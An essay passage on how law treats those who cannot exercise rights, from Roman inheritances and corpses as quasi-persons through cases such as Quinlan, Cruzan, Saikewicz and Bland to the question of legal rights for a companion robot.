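If somebody killed a slave, the *lex Aquilia*, the main Roman statute on damage to property, gave the owner a claim, but a slave who belonged to such an inheritance had no owner. The jurist Celsus, quoted in Justinian's *Digest*, held that the inheritance itself should count as the owner, and that the heir could sue once he had accepted it. Another jurist, Florentinus, wrote that an inheritance takes the place of a person, as a town does. Ulpian thought it continued the dead man's legal role rather than the heir's, while others backdated the heir's ownership to the moment of death.

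All these devices were meant to get the property to the heir undamaged and let business continue in the meantime. Ulpian's version continues the dead man's legal role without implying that he benefited. A legal system can extend a person's legal position beyond death for purely instrumental reasons.

### Jock Adams and his coat

The law on corpses is harder to explain in this way, because a corpse is of little practical use to an heir. The traditional English rule is that nobody owns a dead body. Walter's executor must dispose of his body, but since *Williams v Williams* (1882) English law has not required executors to follow a dead person's burial instructions. Many American states do let people decide what will happen to their bodies after death.

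In the 1870s, American courts also started to give relatives a limited interest in a dead body, called quasi-property. Rogers describes this as a uniquely American category in *Unearthing the Origins of Quasi-Property Status*. Relatives may take possession of the body, keep others away from it and arrange a funeral, but they may not sell it or use it as they like. According to several courts, relatives have these rights only because they have a duty to bury the body decently.

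*Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons* (Leshem, 2024) examines how federal law and the laws of the fifty American states and five territories treat corpses, in areas from criminal law to the licensing of funeral homes. It begins with Jock Adams, who had spent two decades in homeless shelters, jails and prisons and died of an overdose in Washington, D.C., in 2018. The city eventually found his brother, who could not afford a burial, so it paid $485 to cremate the body, placed the ashes in a well-known cemetery and held a memorial service. If Adams had died five miles further north, in Maryland, the state would probably have sent his body to a medical school. That use of his body troubles people, whereas nobody would mind if a state found a good use for his old coat, so people evidently do not regard his body as a mere thing.

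Leshem finds that American law distinguishes corpses from property, rubbish and dead animals. Selling a body is a crime, and creditors may not seize one to make a family pay its debts. A Californian who stole urns containing human ashes argued that he should not be punished twice for one theft. The court disagreed, because stealing the urns was a property crime and disturbing the remains was not. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted crematories from its rules on waste incinerators, stating that the human body should not be considered "solid waste". It did not properly answer critics who pointed out that crematories emit mercury. When Newark turned a cemetery for the poor into a dump, a court made the city restore the site.

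Other laws require people to treat the dead as individuals with names, keep their bodies covered and leave them undisturbed. Leshem calls the interests behind these rules "dignity interests". Leshem also calls dead bodies "quasi-persons", because the law ranks them between things and persons. A corpse has no interest in making its own choices or in feeling well, and it has no responsibilities.

Leshem ranks dead bodies well above venerated objects, below living humans and somewhere near living animals. She supports this ranking by comparing corpses with people who are asleep or incapacitated. Some states punish sexual abuse of a corpse under the same statute as abuse of an incapacitated person, or under a parallel one. In 1988 Georgia's highest court upheld the rape conviction of a man who had killed his victim first. The court reasoned that a woman who is asleep or in a coma does not consent,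 and that he had made this victim "permanently unconscious". Leshem acknowledges that the judges may also have wanted to avoid rewarding him for the killing. Several states also put corpse abuse next to cruelty to animals in their criminal codes and punish it more severely than damage to a flag or a monument.

### The body or the person who died

Leshem's account has a realist and a fictionalist reading. On the realist reading, the law regards the body itself as having dignity interests. In 1936, for example, an Arkansas court wrote that a dead body "had the right of sepulture", meaning burial. On the fictionalist reading, the interests belong to the person who died, and the law treats the body as if it had interests because it is what remains of that person. Judges and legislators speak in both ways. Leshem thinks it reasonable to leave the question open in law, since Americans disagree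 about what happens after death.

Sceptics reply that the law protects only the relatives. A leading American textbook on torts, which Leshem quotes, calls quasi-property "something evolved out of thin air" to compensate survivors for their distress. She answers that relatives may be distressed because they think someone has wronged the dead. She also mentions an 1840 English case in which the court held that if a poor person died under your roof, you had to have the body carried, decently covered, to the place of burial. This duty did not depend on anybody's grief, but it could have been meant to protect public health.

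The limits on consent are better evidence for her view. Most states require medical schools to bury donated bodies decently after using them, even if the donor asked for something else. If the law's only purpose were to respect donors' wishes and relatives' feelings, it would be odd to require a burial that neither wanted. But families may do almost anything with ashes once a crematory has reduced them to pieces of an eighth of an inch or less. James Martel's *Interrupted by Death* (2022) describes a nineteenth-century New York dispute over bodies in a churchyard that raised the question of whether the dead owned themselves. There too, the answer depended on how far the bodies had decayed.

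Unclaimed bodies are the hardest cases for Leshem. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, nearly every state passed an anatomy act that let medical schools dissect them. Supporters argued that dissecting someone as isolated as Adams would hurt the feelings of few relatives. If the law had protected bodies for their own sake, a lack of relatives should have made no difference. Leshem regards this treatment as a failure to respect quasi-persons and proposes reforms. Her criticism may be right, but the acts are also evidence that legislators cared more about mourners than about the dead.

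### Mephisto

Germany and England differ sharply on whether the law should protect a dead person's reputation. In 1936 the exiled German writer Klaus Mann published *Mephisto*, a novel about an actor who advances his career by cooperating with the Nazis. The character strongly resembled Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor once married to Mann's sister. Gründgens died in 1963, and his adopted son sued to stop a West German publisher from selling the book. The son won, and in 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand on a three-to-three vote.

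The court held that the constitutional right to develop one's personality ends at death, because only a living person can have it. But the state's duty to protect human dignity continues, since letting others degrade a person after his death would be incompatible with that dignity. The judges therefore protected Gründgens while leaving it unclear whether he still had a right. They also accepted that a dead person needs less protection as people's memories of him fade. Another publisher brought out the novel in 1981, and nobody stopped it.

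In England, by contrast, a newspaper could falsely report the day after Walter's death that he had stolen from his pupils, and neither Iris nor the executor could sue for the damage to his name. Iris could sue only if the story also defamed her. Even if the story had appeared while Walter was alive and he had sued, his claim would have ended with his death, because the 1934 statute that lets most claims survive makes an exception for defamation. Executors in the United States generally cannot sue over a libel against the dead either.

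Death removes part of the harm. As Smolensky points out, following the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, the story cannot embarrass Walter, but it can still damage his good name and hurt his family. This justifies weaker protection for the dead, but not the English rule, which gives them none. The better justification for that rule is that historians and journalists need to be able to write about dead people without having to defend themselves whenever a descendant is offended.

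Some American states protect a dead person's name and image better than his reputation. Their right of publicity laws let heirs control the commercial use of both. In a 2005 survey that Smolensky cites, this right lasted 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Indiana. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article about companies that use AI to recreate dead people, explains that an interest's survival depends on whether the law treats it as a matter of dignity, consumer protection or property. Interests in dignity generally end at death. An actor's heirs may therefore be able to keep his face out of an advertisement but have no remedy if someone lies about him.

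Other protections also depend on such classifications. *Privacy law and the dead* (Nwabueze and White, 2026) argues that England and Wales do too little to protect the privacy of the dead, although doctors must keep a patient's secrets after the patient dies and copyright lasts for decades. If Walter had written his secrets in a diary, copyright might protect his sentences for 70 years after his death, but not the facts in them.

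### Whether Nora wrongs Walter

People clearly treat the dead with respect, but it is less clear that they owe it to the dead. Nora's broken promise is a useful test because it involves no grieving relatives and no scandal. The law imposed no duty on her, so the question is whether Walter had a moral right.

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, held that a being can have rights if and only if it has, or can have, interests. People ought to look after the Taj Mahal, but nobody does so for its own sake. The building has no wishes, urges, aims or natural direction of growth, so nothing can be good or bad for it. A dog has appetites and simple purposes, so a trustee who manages money left to it is protecting its interests.

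By this test, Walter's corpse, like the Taj Mahal, has no interests, which is a problem for the realist reading of Leshem's account. Feinberg, however, thought that some of a person's interests can survive him, because later events can still fulfil or defeat them. Walter's wish for a pear tree survived him in this way, even though he will never find out whether it is fulfilled, while his ambition to master a difficult sonata ended with his life. Feinberg compared such cases to trespass. Someone who crosses another person's land violates the owner's right even if they do no damage, leave no trace and the owner never hears about it.

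The comparison shows that a person can be wronged without knowing it, but the landowner still exists, and Walter may not. The philosopher Ernest Partridge, whom Smolensky quotes, objected that only a sentient being can have interests. Feinberg later adopted an answer from the philosopher George Pitcher, who held that the victim is the living Walter, not the corpse. By failing to plant the tree, Nora makes it true that Walter spent his last evening relying on a promise that would not be kept. She does this without changing the past, just as a runner who gives up a mile before the finish makes it true that she trained for a race she would not complete.

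David Boonin, another American philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in a 2019 book. Nwabueze and White set out his argument like this:

1. An act can harm a living person without affecting her experiences.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desires is at least one way to harm her.
3. If frustrating a person's desires can harm her, an act can harm her even if it takes place after her death.

One example given of unfelt harm is a 2015 English case about journalists who had listened to people's voicemail without their knowledge. Under Boonin's argument, Nora harms Walter because he wanted the tree and she makes sure he does not get it.

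The second premise is the weakest, because unfelt harm need not involve a desire. A guardian who embezzled the baby Ella's rent would harm her, although a six-week-old has no desires about rent. Boonin still needs a reason to think that frustrated desires are harmful in themselves. If they were, a man who hoped that a stranger on a train would recover from an illness would be made worse off by her death years later, even if he never heard of her again. Nwabueze and White count only desires that are relevant enough to how the person's own life goes. Walter's wish probably qualifies, since it concerned his marriage.

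Matthew Kramer defends rights for the dead differently in *Do Animals and Dead People Have Legal Rights?* He points out that a dead person continues to influence events, is remembered by others and leaves possessions behind. Kramer thinks the person can be said to still exist in these respects. Nwabueze and White explain that, on his version of the interest theory, a duty can give someone a right by protecting one of his interests, even if that interest isn't important enough to justify the duty. This fits legal rights well, and Walter's executor owes legal duties that protect Walter's wishes.

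Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, agrees that the dead can hold rights but thinks Kramer is wrong to base those rights on how the dead figure in the lives of the living. Nora's case supports this criticism. The only trace of Walter's wish is in her memory, so if his right depended on such traces, she could weaken it by forgetting him. Kramer replies that Bowen confuses whether the dead can hold rights with how long those rights last. But Nora should not be able to shorten Walter's right by forgetting, either. For Bowen, the question is whether the broken promise makes Walter's life go worse, which leads back to Feinberg and Boonin.

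Smolensky mainly asks which surviving interests the law should protect. She thinks the law can protect an interest only if some record of it survives, on paper or in somebody's mind. Courts then consider whether the dead person's wish can still be carried out, how important the interest is, how much time has passed and whether living people would suffer. Planting Walter's pear tree is possible and harmless, but the only witness to the promise is Nora, who broke it, and nobody can enforce it against her. Walter could have avoided this by leaving Nora £1,000 in his will on condition that she planted the tree. Courts enforce much more intrusive conditions. One American court upheld a bequest that required three sons to marry women of "true Greek blood" and Orthodox religion, though not the parts that encouraged divorce.

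She also argues that judges would not keep talking about the rights of the dead if they only wanted to influence the living. That is weak evidence, since Roman jurists could call an inheritance an owner without believing it had a point of view. Still, courts sometimes side with the dead even when the living lose something as a result, as those sons did.

Someone who thinks that only the living have rights can explain most of this law. People save more if they know that their wills will take effect, and they die more calmly if they expect a decent funeral. This view also explains why protection tends to fade as the people who knew the dead person die. Proponents of the will theory of rights have their own reason to accept this view, because Walter can no longer release Nora from her promise or insist that she keep it.

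Nora's secret is harder for this view to explain, because no living person is worse off and nobody's trust in promises declines. Defenders can reply that deathbed promises would comfort nobody if people felt free to break them whenever they could get away with it. That is a good reason for Nora to plant the tree, but it makes her failure an offence against a useful practice, not against Walter. If she never intended to keep her word, she wronged him by deceiving him while he was alive. If she was sincere but later didn't bother to plant the tree, most people would still say that she had let Walter down. Feinberg's later view explains this judgment better than the others do, but it relies on Walter having once cared about the tree, so it doesn't support rights for something that has never cared about anything.

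## How the law gives rights to people who cannot exercise them

Walter cared about his pear tree while he was alive, but some living people have never been able to form such a wish, and others lost consciousness without leaving instructions. People in both groups are legal persons, with rights that nobody expects them to use.

An adult who falls into a coma is in much the same position as the baby Ella, who owns a house that only her guardian can manage. The adult still owns her flat, a burglar who breaks into it wrongs her, and a representative can sue him in her name.

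The ability to act in law also varies from one decision to the next. Suppose Ruth, the widow with the companion robot, develops dementia in her nursing home. She may no longer understand the terms of her son's plan to sell her flat, but she can still say who should visit her and what she doesn't want to eat. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 therefore requires capacity to be judged for each particular decision at the time it arises. A person is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks it.

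People who need a representative differ in their past, present and future abilities. Ella will normally grow up to make her own decisions. Ruth has already formed a lifetime of opinions. Many people with intellectual disabilities can decide most things for themselves, but a few have never been able to understand a medical choice, although they feel pain and have strong likes and dislikes. A patient in a coma has her eyes closed and cannot be woken. If she survives without recovering, she usually passes within weeks into a vegetative state, in which she opens her eyes, sleeps and wakes, but shows no sign of awareness. Her brain stem still works, so she is not brain-dead, and the law regards her as alive.

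### Patients who turn out to be aware

Doctors diagnose a vegetative state mainly from behaviour, which can mislead them. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman with this diagnosis while asking her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Her brain activity was similar to that of healthy volunteers. In 2010 members of the same group reported on a man who could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other.

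Such patients are not rare. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a study of 241 people with brain injuries who showed no visible response to commands. Brain scans or recordings of electrical activity showed that 60 of them, a quarter, were following instructions in their heads. The tests missed most of the patients who could visibly follow commands, so a negative result does not prove that a patient is unaware.

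A law that withdrew rights from everyone who seemed unresponsive would withdraw them from some people who are conscious and can hear. This is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why a patient who really is unaware should have rights. Scans of Anthony Bland, for example, whose case reached the House of Lords, showed watery fluid where his cerebral cortex had been.

### Two ways of deciding for someone else

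Somebody has to decide whether an unconscious patient should have an operation, because not operating is also a decision. Courts have developed two main methods for making such decisions. Under *substituted judgment*, the representative tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under *best interests*, the representative chooses what would be best for the patient. As with Ella's guardian, substituted judgment partly preserves the will theory of rights, while best interests fits the interest theory.

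If a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood transfusions is unconscious and bleeding, substituted judgment would follow his refusal, while a doctor who considered only his health would give him blood. (In England, a clear refusal made in advance binds the doctor whichever method applies to other patients.) The methods differ less if his interests include living by his own values, and the 2005 Act requires people deciding for him to consider his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

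According to *Tipping the Scales*, an article on guardianship in Massachusetts, English judges devised substituted judgment to make gifts from the property of people who could not manage their own affairs. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), Lord Eldon was willing to support a mentally ill man's relatives from his surplus income, because the man would probably have done so himself. American courts later extended the idea to medical decisions. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), by the Committee for Public Counsel Services, describes the procedure in Massachusetts, where only a court can authorise certain serious treatments for someone who cannot decide, except in an emergency. The judge must first find that the person cannot make the decision competently, and then, after a full hearing with the person present, work out what that person would choose if able to.

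### Karen Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan

In April 1975 Karen Quinlan, a young woman from New Jersey, stopped breathing at least twice, for fifteen minutes each time. She never regained awareness, and her doctors believed she would die without a respirator. Her father asked the courts to make him her guardian with authority to have it removed. The doctors, the hospital and the state opposed him.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in *In re Quinlan* (1976) that the father of Karen Quinlan, who was unconscious, could have her respirator switched off. The judges held that her constitutional right of privacy included refusing treatment, and that this right grew stronger as the treatment became more invasive and the chance of recovery fell. They reasoned that she could have made this choice herself if she had miraculously woken for a moment and understood her condition. Her father had no parental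 right to make it, but he could exercise her right for her if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed.

Quinlan's mother, her sister and a friend had testified that she did not want machines to prolong her life in such a condition. The court gave these remarks little weight because she had made them about other people's illnesses. It still asked her family to judge what she would have chosen, and added that the overwhelming majority of people would refuse treatment in her position. This is a weak form of substituted judgment, since what most people want is a poor guide to what Quinlan wanted. The court allowed it mainly because she would otherwise have lost her right when she became unable to use it. She continued to breathe after doctors removed the respirator, and lived until 1985.

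Missouri was much stricter about evidence. Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in January 1983 and went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She could breathe unaided but received food and water through a tube, which her parents later wanted to stop. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". A trial judge thought this was enough to grant her parents' request, but Missouri's highest court called the conversation unreliable and demanded clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

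The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) upheld, by five votes to four, Missouri's demand for proof that a choice to refuse tube feeding is the patient's own. The majority assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse food and water by tube, but did not accept that an incompetent person must have the same right, because she cannot make the choice needed to exercise it. A state may let a representative choose for her, but may require this proof even when her parents are loving and sincere. LSU Law Center's *The U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling* compares the Missouri rule to the formalities for wills, which exist because the dead cannot come to court to dispute claims about what they wanted.

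The majority also argued that wrongly ending treatment is worse than wrongly continuing it. If Cruzan was kept alive by mistake, someone might discover new evidence or a new treatment, but nobody could undo her death. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that both mistakes are irrevocable from the patient's point of view, since nobody can give her back the years she spent in a condition she would have hated. His reply is persuasive if Cruzan had firm views, but the court could not tell whether she did. EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* reports that the Missouri courts eventually accepted new evidence and granted the family's request. Cruzan died in December 1990.

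### A man who had never had a view

Joseph Saikewicz had spent most of his life in Massachusetts state institutions. In April 1976, when he was 67 and had a mental age of about three, doctors found that he had leukaemia. According to *Reconciling Quinlan and Saikewicz*, chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 50 per cent chance of remission lasting 2 to 13 months or more, but it would have many unpleasant side effects. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months, with relatively little pain. A probate judge decided against the treatment in May. The state's highest court affirmed the decision in July, and Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September. The court published its reasons in 1977.

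The decision relied on the right of privacy and on the common-law rule that doctors need informed consent. A 1979 opinion of the Massachusetts Appeals Court summarises its main holding as being that competent and incompetent people have the same substantive right to decline treatment that might prolong their lives, and that substituted judgment is the way to give effect to it. In 1990, the judges in *Cruzan* refused to assume that incompetent people have the same right.

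Saikewicz had never had an opinion about chemotherapy. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be. Most people with his disease accept chemotherapy because they hope to live longer. Saikewicz would have felt sick, and strangers might have held him down for the injections, and he would not have known why.

It is hard to make sense of the imagined competent person who is supposed to be choosing. A competent Saikewicz would have understood the treatment, which would have removed the main objection to giving it. In 1981 New York's highest court refused to consider what John Storar, a 52-year-old man with cancer and a mental age of about eighteen months, would have chosen if he were competent. It cited an expert who compared the question to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. The court allowed Storar's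 transfusions to continue over his mother's objection.

The Massachusetts judges had good reasons for their decision, but those reasons were about Saikewicz's welfare rather than his choice. They weighed the fear and pain he would feel against the months he might gain, which is a best-interests test. Calling the result his choice implied that he had some control over it. The court was right to consider how the treatment would affect *him*, and it expressly refused to treat his life as less valuable because of his disability.

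### Anthony Bland's interests

Anthony Bland was 17 when the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in April 1989 cut off the oxygen to his brain. He had never said what he would want if he lost consciousness for good. After more than three years, his parents and doctors wanted to stop feeding him through a tube.

In *Airedale NHS Trust v. Bland* (1993), all five judges in the House of Lords agreed that the doctors could lawfully stop treating Bland. English courts then had no power to consent to treatment on behalf of an incompetent adult, and Lord Goff rejected the American substituted judgment test in favour of best interests. In his view, the court had to find only that continuing treatment was not in Bland's interests, not that it would be good for him to die. Treatment could do nothing for Bland because he was "totally unconscious" and would never improve, so continuing it was not in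 his interests.

The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that if Bland felt no pain or humiliation, keeping him alive did not harm him, so there was nothing to weigh against the value of his life. Lord Justice Hoffmann had rejected this argument in the Court of Appeal, in a judgment reprinted in the House of Lords' law report, *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993). He thought it was wrong to assume that people have interests only in what they consciously experience. People carry out wills partly because they think that ignoring them would wrong the dead. Similarly, Bland could have an interest in his privacy, his dignity and how he died without being aware of them.

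Lord Mustill disagreed. Bland did not know what was happening to his body and could not be affronted by it, so it stretched the idea of personal rights too far to give him an interest in ending other people's distress. In Mustill's words, "he has no best interests of any kind". He reached the same result by a different route:

1. Stopping the feeding is an omission, which is a crime only if the doctors have a duty to continue.
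2. Doctors may treat a patient who cannot consent if the treatment is in his interests.
3. At first Bland might have recovered, so treatment was in his interests and the doctors had a duty to provide it.
4. Once all hope had gone, so had his interest in being kept alive, and with it both the justification for treating him and the duty to do so.

Mustill himself called the distinction between acts and omissions morally and intellectually dubious. His argument also does not explain why doctors still needed a justification for putting tubes into Bland if Bland had no interests left. The rule against touching people without their consent seems to have protected him even after it could no longer benefit him. It would also have been murder for a doctor to give him a lethal injection. Lord Goff added that a malicious stranger who switched off a life support machine would be in a quite different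 position from a doctor. Bland therefore kept strong legal protection that neither his experiences nor his prospects could explain.

Hoffmann explains this better, but he openly declined to analyse whether the feelings behind his view were rational. He thought it enough that they were too deeply rooted for the law to ignore. He also inferred from what Bland's family said about him that Bland would probably have chosen to die. The interests Hoffmann described were therefore partly those Bland had before he was injured at the match. Feinberg's explanation of why the dead can have interests similarly depends on what they cared about in life.

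English courts have since become less involved. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need not ask a judge before withdrawing a feeding tube if they and the family agree on what is best for the patient.

### From deciding for people to supporting them

In all four cases, the courts assumed that someone else had to decide. By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, reaffirms that disabled people are persons before the law everywhere. It requires states to recognise that they have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must provide the support people need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. The article also protects their right to own and inherit property and to control their own finances.

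General Comment No. 1, published in 2014 by the committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, defines legal capacity as both holding rights and exercising them. A country therefore does not comply if it lets disabled people own property but leaves guardians in control of it. *Mental* capacity means a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and over time. According to the committee, a lack of this skill never justifies taking away legal capacity. States must therefore replace substituted decision-making, in which a guardian decides, with supported decision-making, in which the disabled person decides.

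The case of Jenny Hatch shows the difference between guardianship and supported decision-making. Hatch, a Virginian with Down's syndrome, wanted to live with friends who employed her. Her mother and stepfather sought guardianship, and she spent months in group homes against her will. In 2013 a judge let her live with the friends and made them her guardians for only one year, to help her move to supported decision-making. A supporter might explain a lease in simple words or go with her to the bank, but Hatch would decide whether to sign.

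Disability advocates have several reasons for rejecting the idea that legal standing depends on mental ability. Everyone relies on advice, and people without disabilities are allowed to marry badly or waste their savings without first passing a test. How well someone decides also depends on whether others have explained the choice. And the people who set and apply the tests have often abused them. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Substituted judgment has not always protected people either. *Tipping the Scales* mentions a settlement that required the Judge Rotenberg Center, a Massachusetts institution for disabled people, to obtain such a judgment before using "aversive" treatment. The center's methods included electric shocks to the skin, which a court could therefore authorise by finding that the person would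 have chosen them.

The committee's position is much harder to apply to someone like Bland, because no amount of support would have enabled him to decide anything. In such cases, the committee wants decision-makers to use the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of his best interests. For Bland, this would have meant asking his family what he was like, which is very close to substituted judgment. A supporter could have noticed what frightened or comforted Saikewicz, but she would still not have known whether he wanted chemotherapy.

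Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists objected in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's reading could endanger the people it was meant to protect. A man with acute psychosis might refuse treatment because he thinks his doctors are poisoning him. If they respect his refusal, he could lose his health, his liberty or his life, though he might be grateful for treatment a month later. His present preference also conflicts with values he has held for years, and the committee gives little guidance on which is his real will. If mental disability may never affect legal capacity, it is also hard to see how it could excuse someone from a crime. The UN human rights office concluded in 2009 that defences based on mental disability would have to be abolished.

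Many governments have not gone as far as the committee wants. Canada ratified the Convention but reserved the right to keep using substituted decisions in appropriate circumstances. Peru abolished guardianship for most disabled adults in 2018, but its civil code makes an exception for people in a coma who had not already named a supporter. The exception is sensible. The case for support is very strong for people like Hatch, who know what they want and need help getting it, but a patient with no detectable wishes needs someone to decide for her. Under Article 12, even that patient remains a person before the law.

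### Why an unaware patient has rights

The courts and the Convention offer four grounds for these rights: what the person can experience now, what she wanted in the past, her chance of recovery, and her membership of the human community. The table shows how the first three apply to people discussed in this section.

| Person | Experiences now | Past wishes about treatment | Chance of gaining or regaining capacity |
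|---|---|---|---|
| Ella, six weeks old | Yes | None | Very good |
| Ruth, with dementia | Yes | Yes | Very small |
| Joseph Saikewicz | Yes | None | None |
| Nancy Cruzan | Doubtful: the Missouri court thought her grimaces might show pain | Yes, but hard to prove | Almost none |
| Anthony Bland | None | None stated; his family inferred them | None |

Present interests are the most straightforward ground, and they are enough for Ella, Ruth and Saikewicz. They can also conflict with past wishes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose manuscript Hoffmann had read before deciding Bland's case, discussed Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. He supposed that, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. Dworkin thought doctors should obey it, because people have an interest in the shape of their whole lives as well as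 in pleasant days. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo was now enjoying her life and no longer cared about the document. Dresser is more convincing about Margo, who would lose something she values. Her objection does not apply to Cruzan if Cruzan was unaware, since following her earlier wishes would not have deprived her of anything she enjoyed.

A chance of recovery explains why doctors should treat a patient who arrives unconscious, but it cannot fully explain her rights, because Bland kept his rights after the doctors gave up hope. Basing rights on a chance of recovery would also give Saikewicz less protection than Ella, although both could suffer.

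Only the fourth ground covers everyone in the table. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Kurki cites, gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, and no court in the four cases asked whether the patient still qualified as a person. American courts and legislatures have rarely tried to say what makes someone a person. *The Role of Personhood in Treatment Decisions Made by Courts* finds that they broadly outlined personhood only in relation to slavery.

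Philosophers disagree about whether being human can matter in itself. Jeff McMahan argues that species is a biological fact with no more moral importance in itself than race. If an animal and a human have the same mental abilities, he sees no reason to give the human a higher status just for being human. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, compares being human to being part of a family. Parents owe their child care whatever her abilities, and every human being, even one whom everyone has forgotten, is, as Kittay puts it, some mother's child. McMahan can reply that a family tie gives relatives special duties but does not show why strangers should share them.

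The law has a good reason to include every living human even if this dispute remains unsettled. Judges can establish that a patient is human without measuring her intelligence or guessing what she feels, and officials with the power to exclude people for failing a mental test have abused it. This reason is instrumental, in Kurki's sense, and it supports a firm rule even for a patient who could not benefit from it herself. It does not show that Bland had an interest in being alive in 1993, and the judges who let him die did not think he had one.

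## Whether these human cases support rights for robots

Anthony Bland remained a legal person for almost four years after he lost consciousness. If the law can give rights to someone who has no awareness, it may seem unfair to deny a robot rights for lacking awareness.

Suppose everyone agrees that Ruth's companion robot feels nothing. Her son Daniel is about to erase its memory and sell it. Clara, who campaigns for robot rights, asks a court to appoint her as its guardian so that she can stop him. Daniel's lawyer objects that a machine without awareness cannot have rights. Clara answers:

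1. The law gives rights to some people who are dead or permanently unaware.
2. So a holder of rights does not have to be aware of anything.
3. So the robot's lack of awareness cannot prevent it from having rights.

The first step, that some people without awareness have legal rights, is debatable for the dead, because the laws that protect them may serve the living instead. But Bland's case is enough to support it, since a visitor who took his watch would still have stolen from him. The second step follows, because a single right-holder without awareness shows that the law does not require awareness for rights.

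The third step is true only in a limited sense. Musicians enter a concert hall without tickets, so a ticket is not always necessary, but a stranger without one still needs some other reason to be let in. Clara has shown that Daniel's lawyer cannot win merely by pointing out that the robot is unaware, but she still has to show that the robot has something for a guardian to protect.

### From trees to computers

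*Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972) proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers, and the idea of appointing a guardian for something that isn't human owes much to it. When a factory polluted a stream, the common law of the time generally allowed only people with land downstream to sue. If the pollution cost a hundred of them $100 a year each, perhaps none would think a lawsuit worth the trouble, although together they lost $10,000 a year. If they did sue, the court would count only their losses. In Stone's example, pollution does $10,000 of damage a year to the stream, but the neighbours who sue lose only $3,000. If stopping would cost the factory more than $3,000, it might prefer to pay the neighbours and keep polluting, and none of the money would go towards restocking the fish.

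Stone held that something has legal rights only if it can bring a lawsuit, the court takes the injury to it into account, and the remedy benefits it. He answered the objection that streams cannot speak by pointing out that "corporations cannot speak either", and neither can infants or estates. He recommended treating a natural object like a person who can no longer manage her own affairs. An environmental group could ask a court to appoint it as a river's guardian, then inspect the water and sue in the river's name. The court could replace a guardian that had a conflict of interest. He suggested that the attorney general might oversee the guardian, as with charities, since no human beneficiary would.

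Stone limited his article to natural objects, but he hoped readers would see where his analysis also applied to "humanoids, computers, and so forth". Clara's application follows his procedure almost exactly.

He also argued that each extension of rights had sounded unthinkable beforehand. In 1875, for example, Wisconsin's highest court refused to let a woman practise law because it thought nature had destined women for the home. This is a good reason not to dismiss Clara's claim just because it sounds absurd, but many proposals that sound absurd are absurd. The woman in Wisconsin could also explain for herself what the court was denying her.

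Stone expected people to object that a guardian could not know what a forest needs. He answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell what the United States needed. But a lawn needs water to stay green, which is what its owner wants. Ruth's robot, like a torch, needs a charged battery to do what its manufacturer built it to do. A court could even base the robot's damages on the cost of restoring its memory, just as Stone wanted courts to use the cost of restoring a stream, but it could also base a car's damages on the cost of repairs. Clara could therefore find out how to keep the robot running without learning whether running is good for it.

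A river's guardian may be useful even if nothing is good or bad for the river, because people and animals depend on clean water. Nobody except perhaps Ruth depends in this way on the contents of the robot's memory.

People who agree about little else now want to extend legal personhood. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), an article on Lisa Siraganian's book *The Problem of Personhood*, mentions a New Zealand bill to recognise whales as legal persons, a coalition of tribes that granted this status to the Colorado River, and a governor of Puerto Rico who granted it to zygotes. The article suggests that this may reflect ideological confusion. But campaigners can use the same legal device for different ends without being confused, though each has to justify those ends separately. The tribes want to save a river from overuse, and their success would not settle what a judge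 should do about Ruth's robot.

### Solaiman's test

The legal scholar S. M. Solaiman set a stricter condition in *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees* (2017), arguing that a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights and must be subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans. He concluded that companies qualify but chimpanzees and robots do not. Bryson (2016), the AI researcher who advised against building robots that people owe anything to, praised the article on her blog when it was new. She explained that justice requires means of redress and coercion, so a legal person has to know its rights and be able to claim them as a member of society.

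Baby Ella, who inherited a house at six weeks old, fails this test, and so did Bland. A representative could exercise their rights for them, but Clara is offering to do the same for the robot. If that were enough, anything with a willing guardian would qualify.

Another answer comes from the New York court that refused in 2014 to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, a decision that Solaiman discusses. The judges conceded in a footnote that some humans are less able than others to bear legal duties, but they thought this made no difference because human beings collectively have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility. On this view, Ella is a person because of what other humans can do. But if a group's most capable members can qualify the whole group, a single AI system that could bear duties might make all other AI systems persons, including very simple chatbots. Anyone who wants to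 avoid this result has to explain why human beings are the right group to consider, and they cannot do that by citing an ability that Ella lacks.

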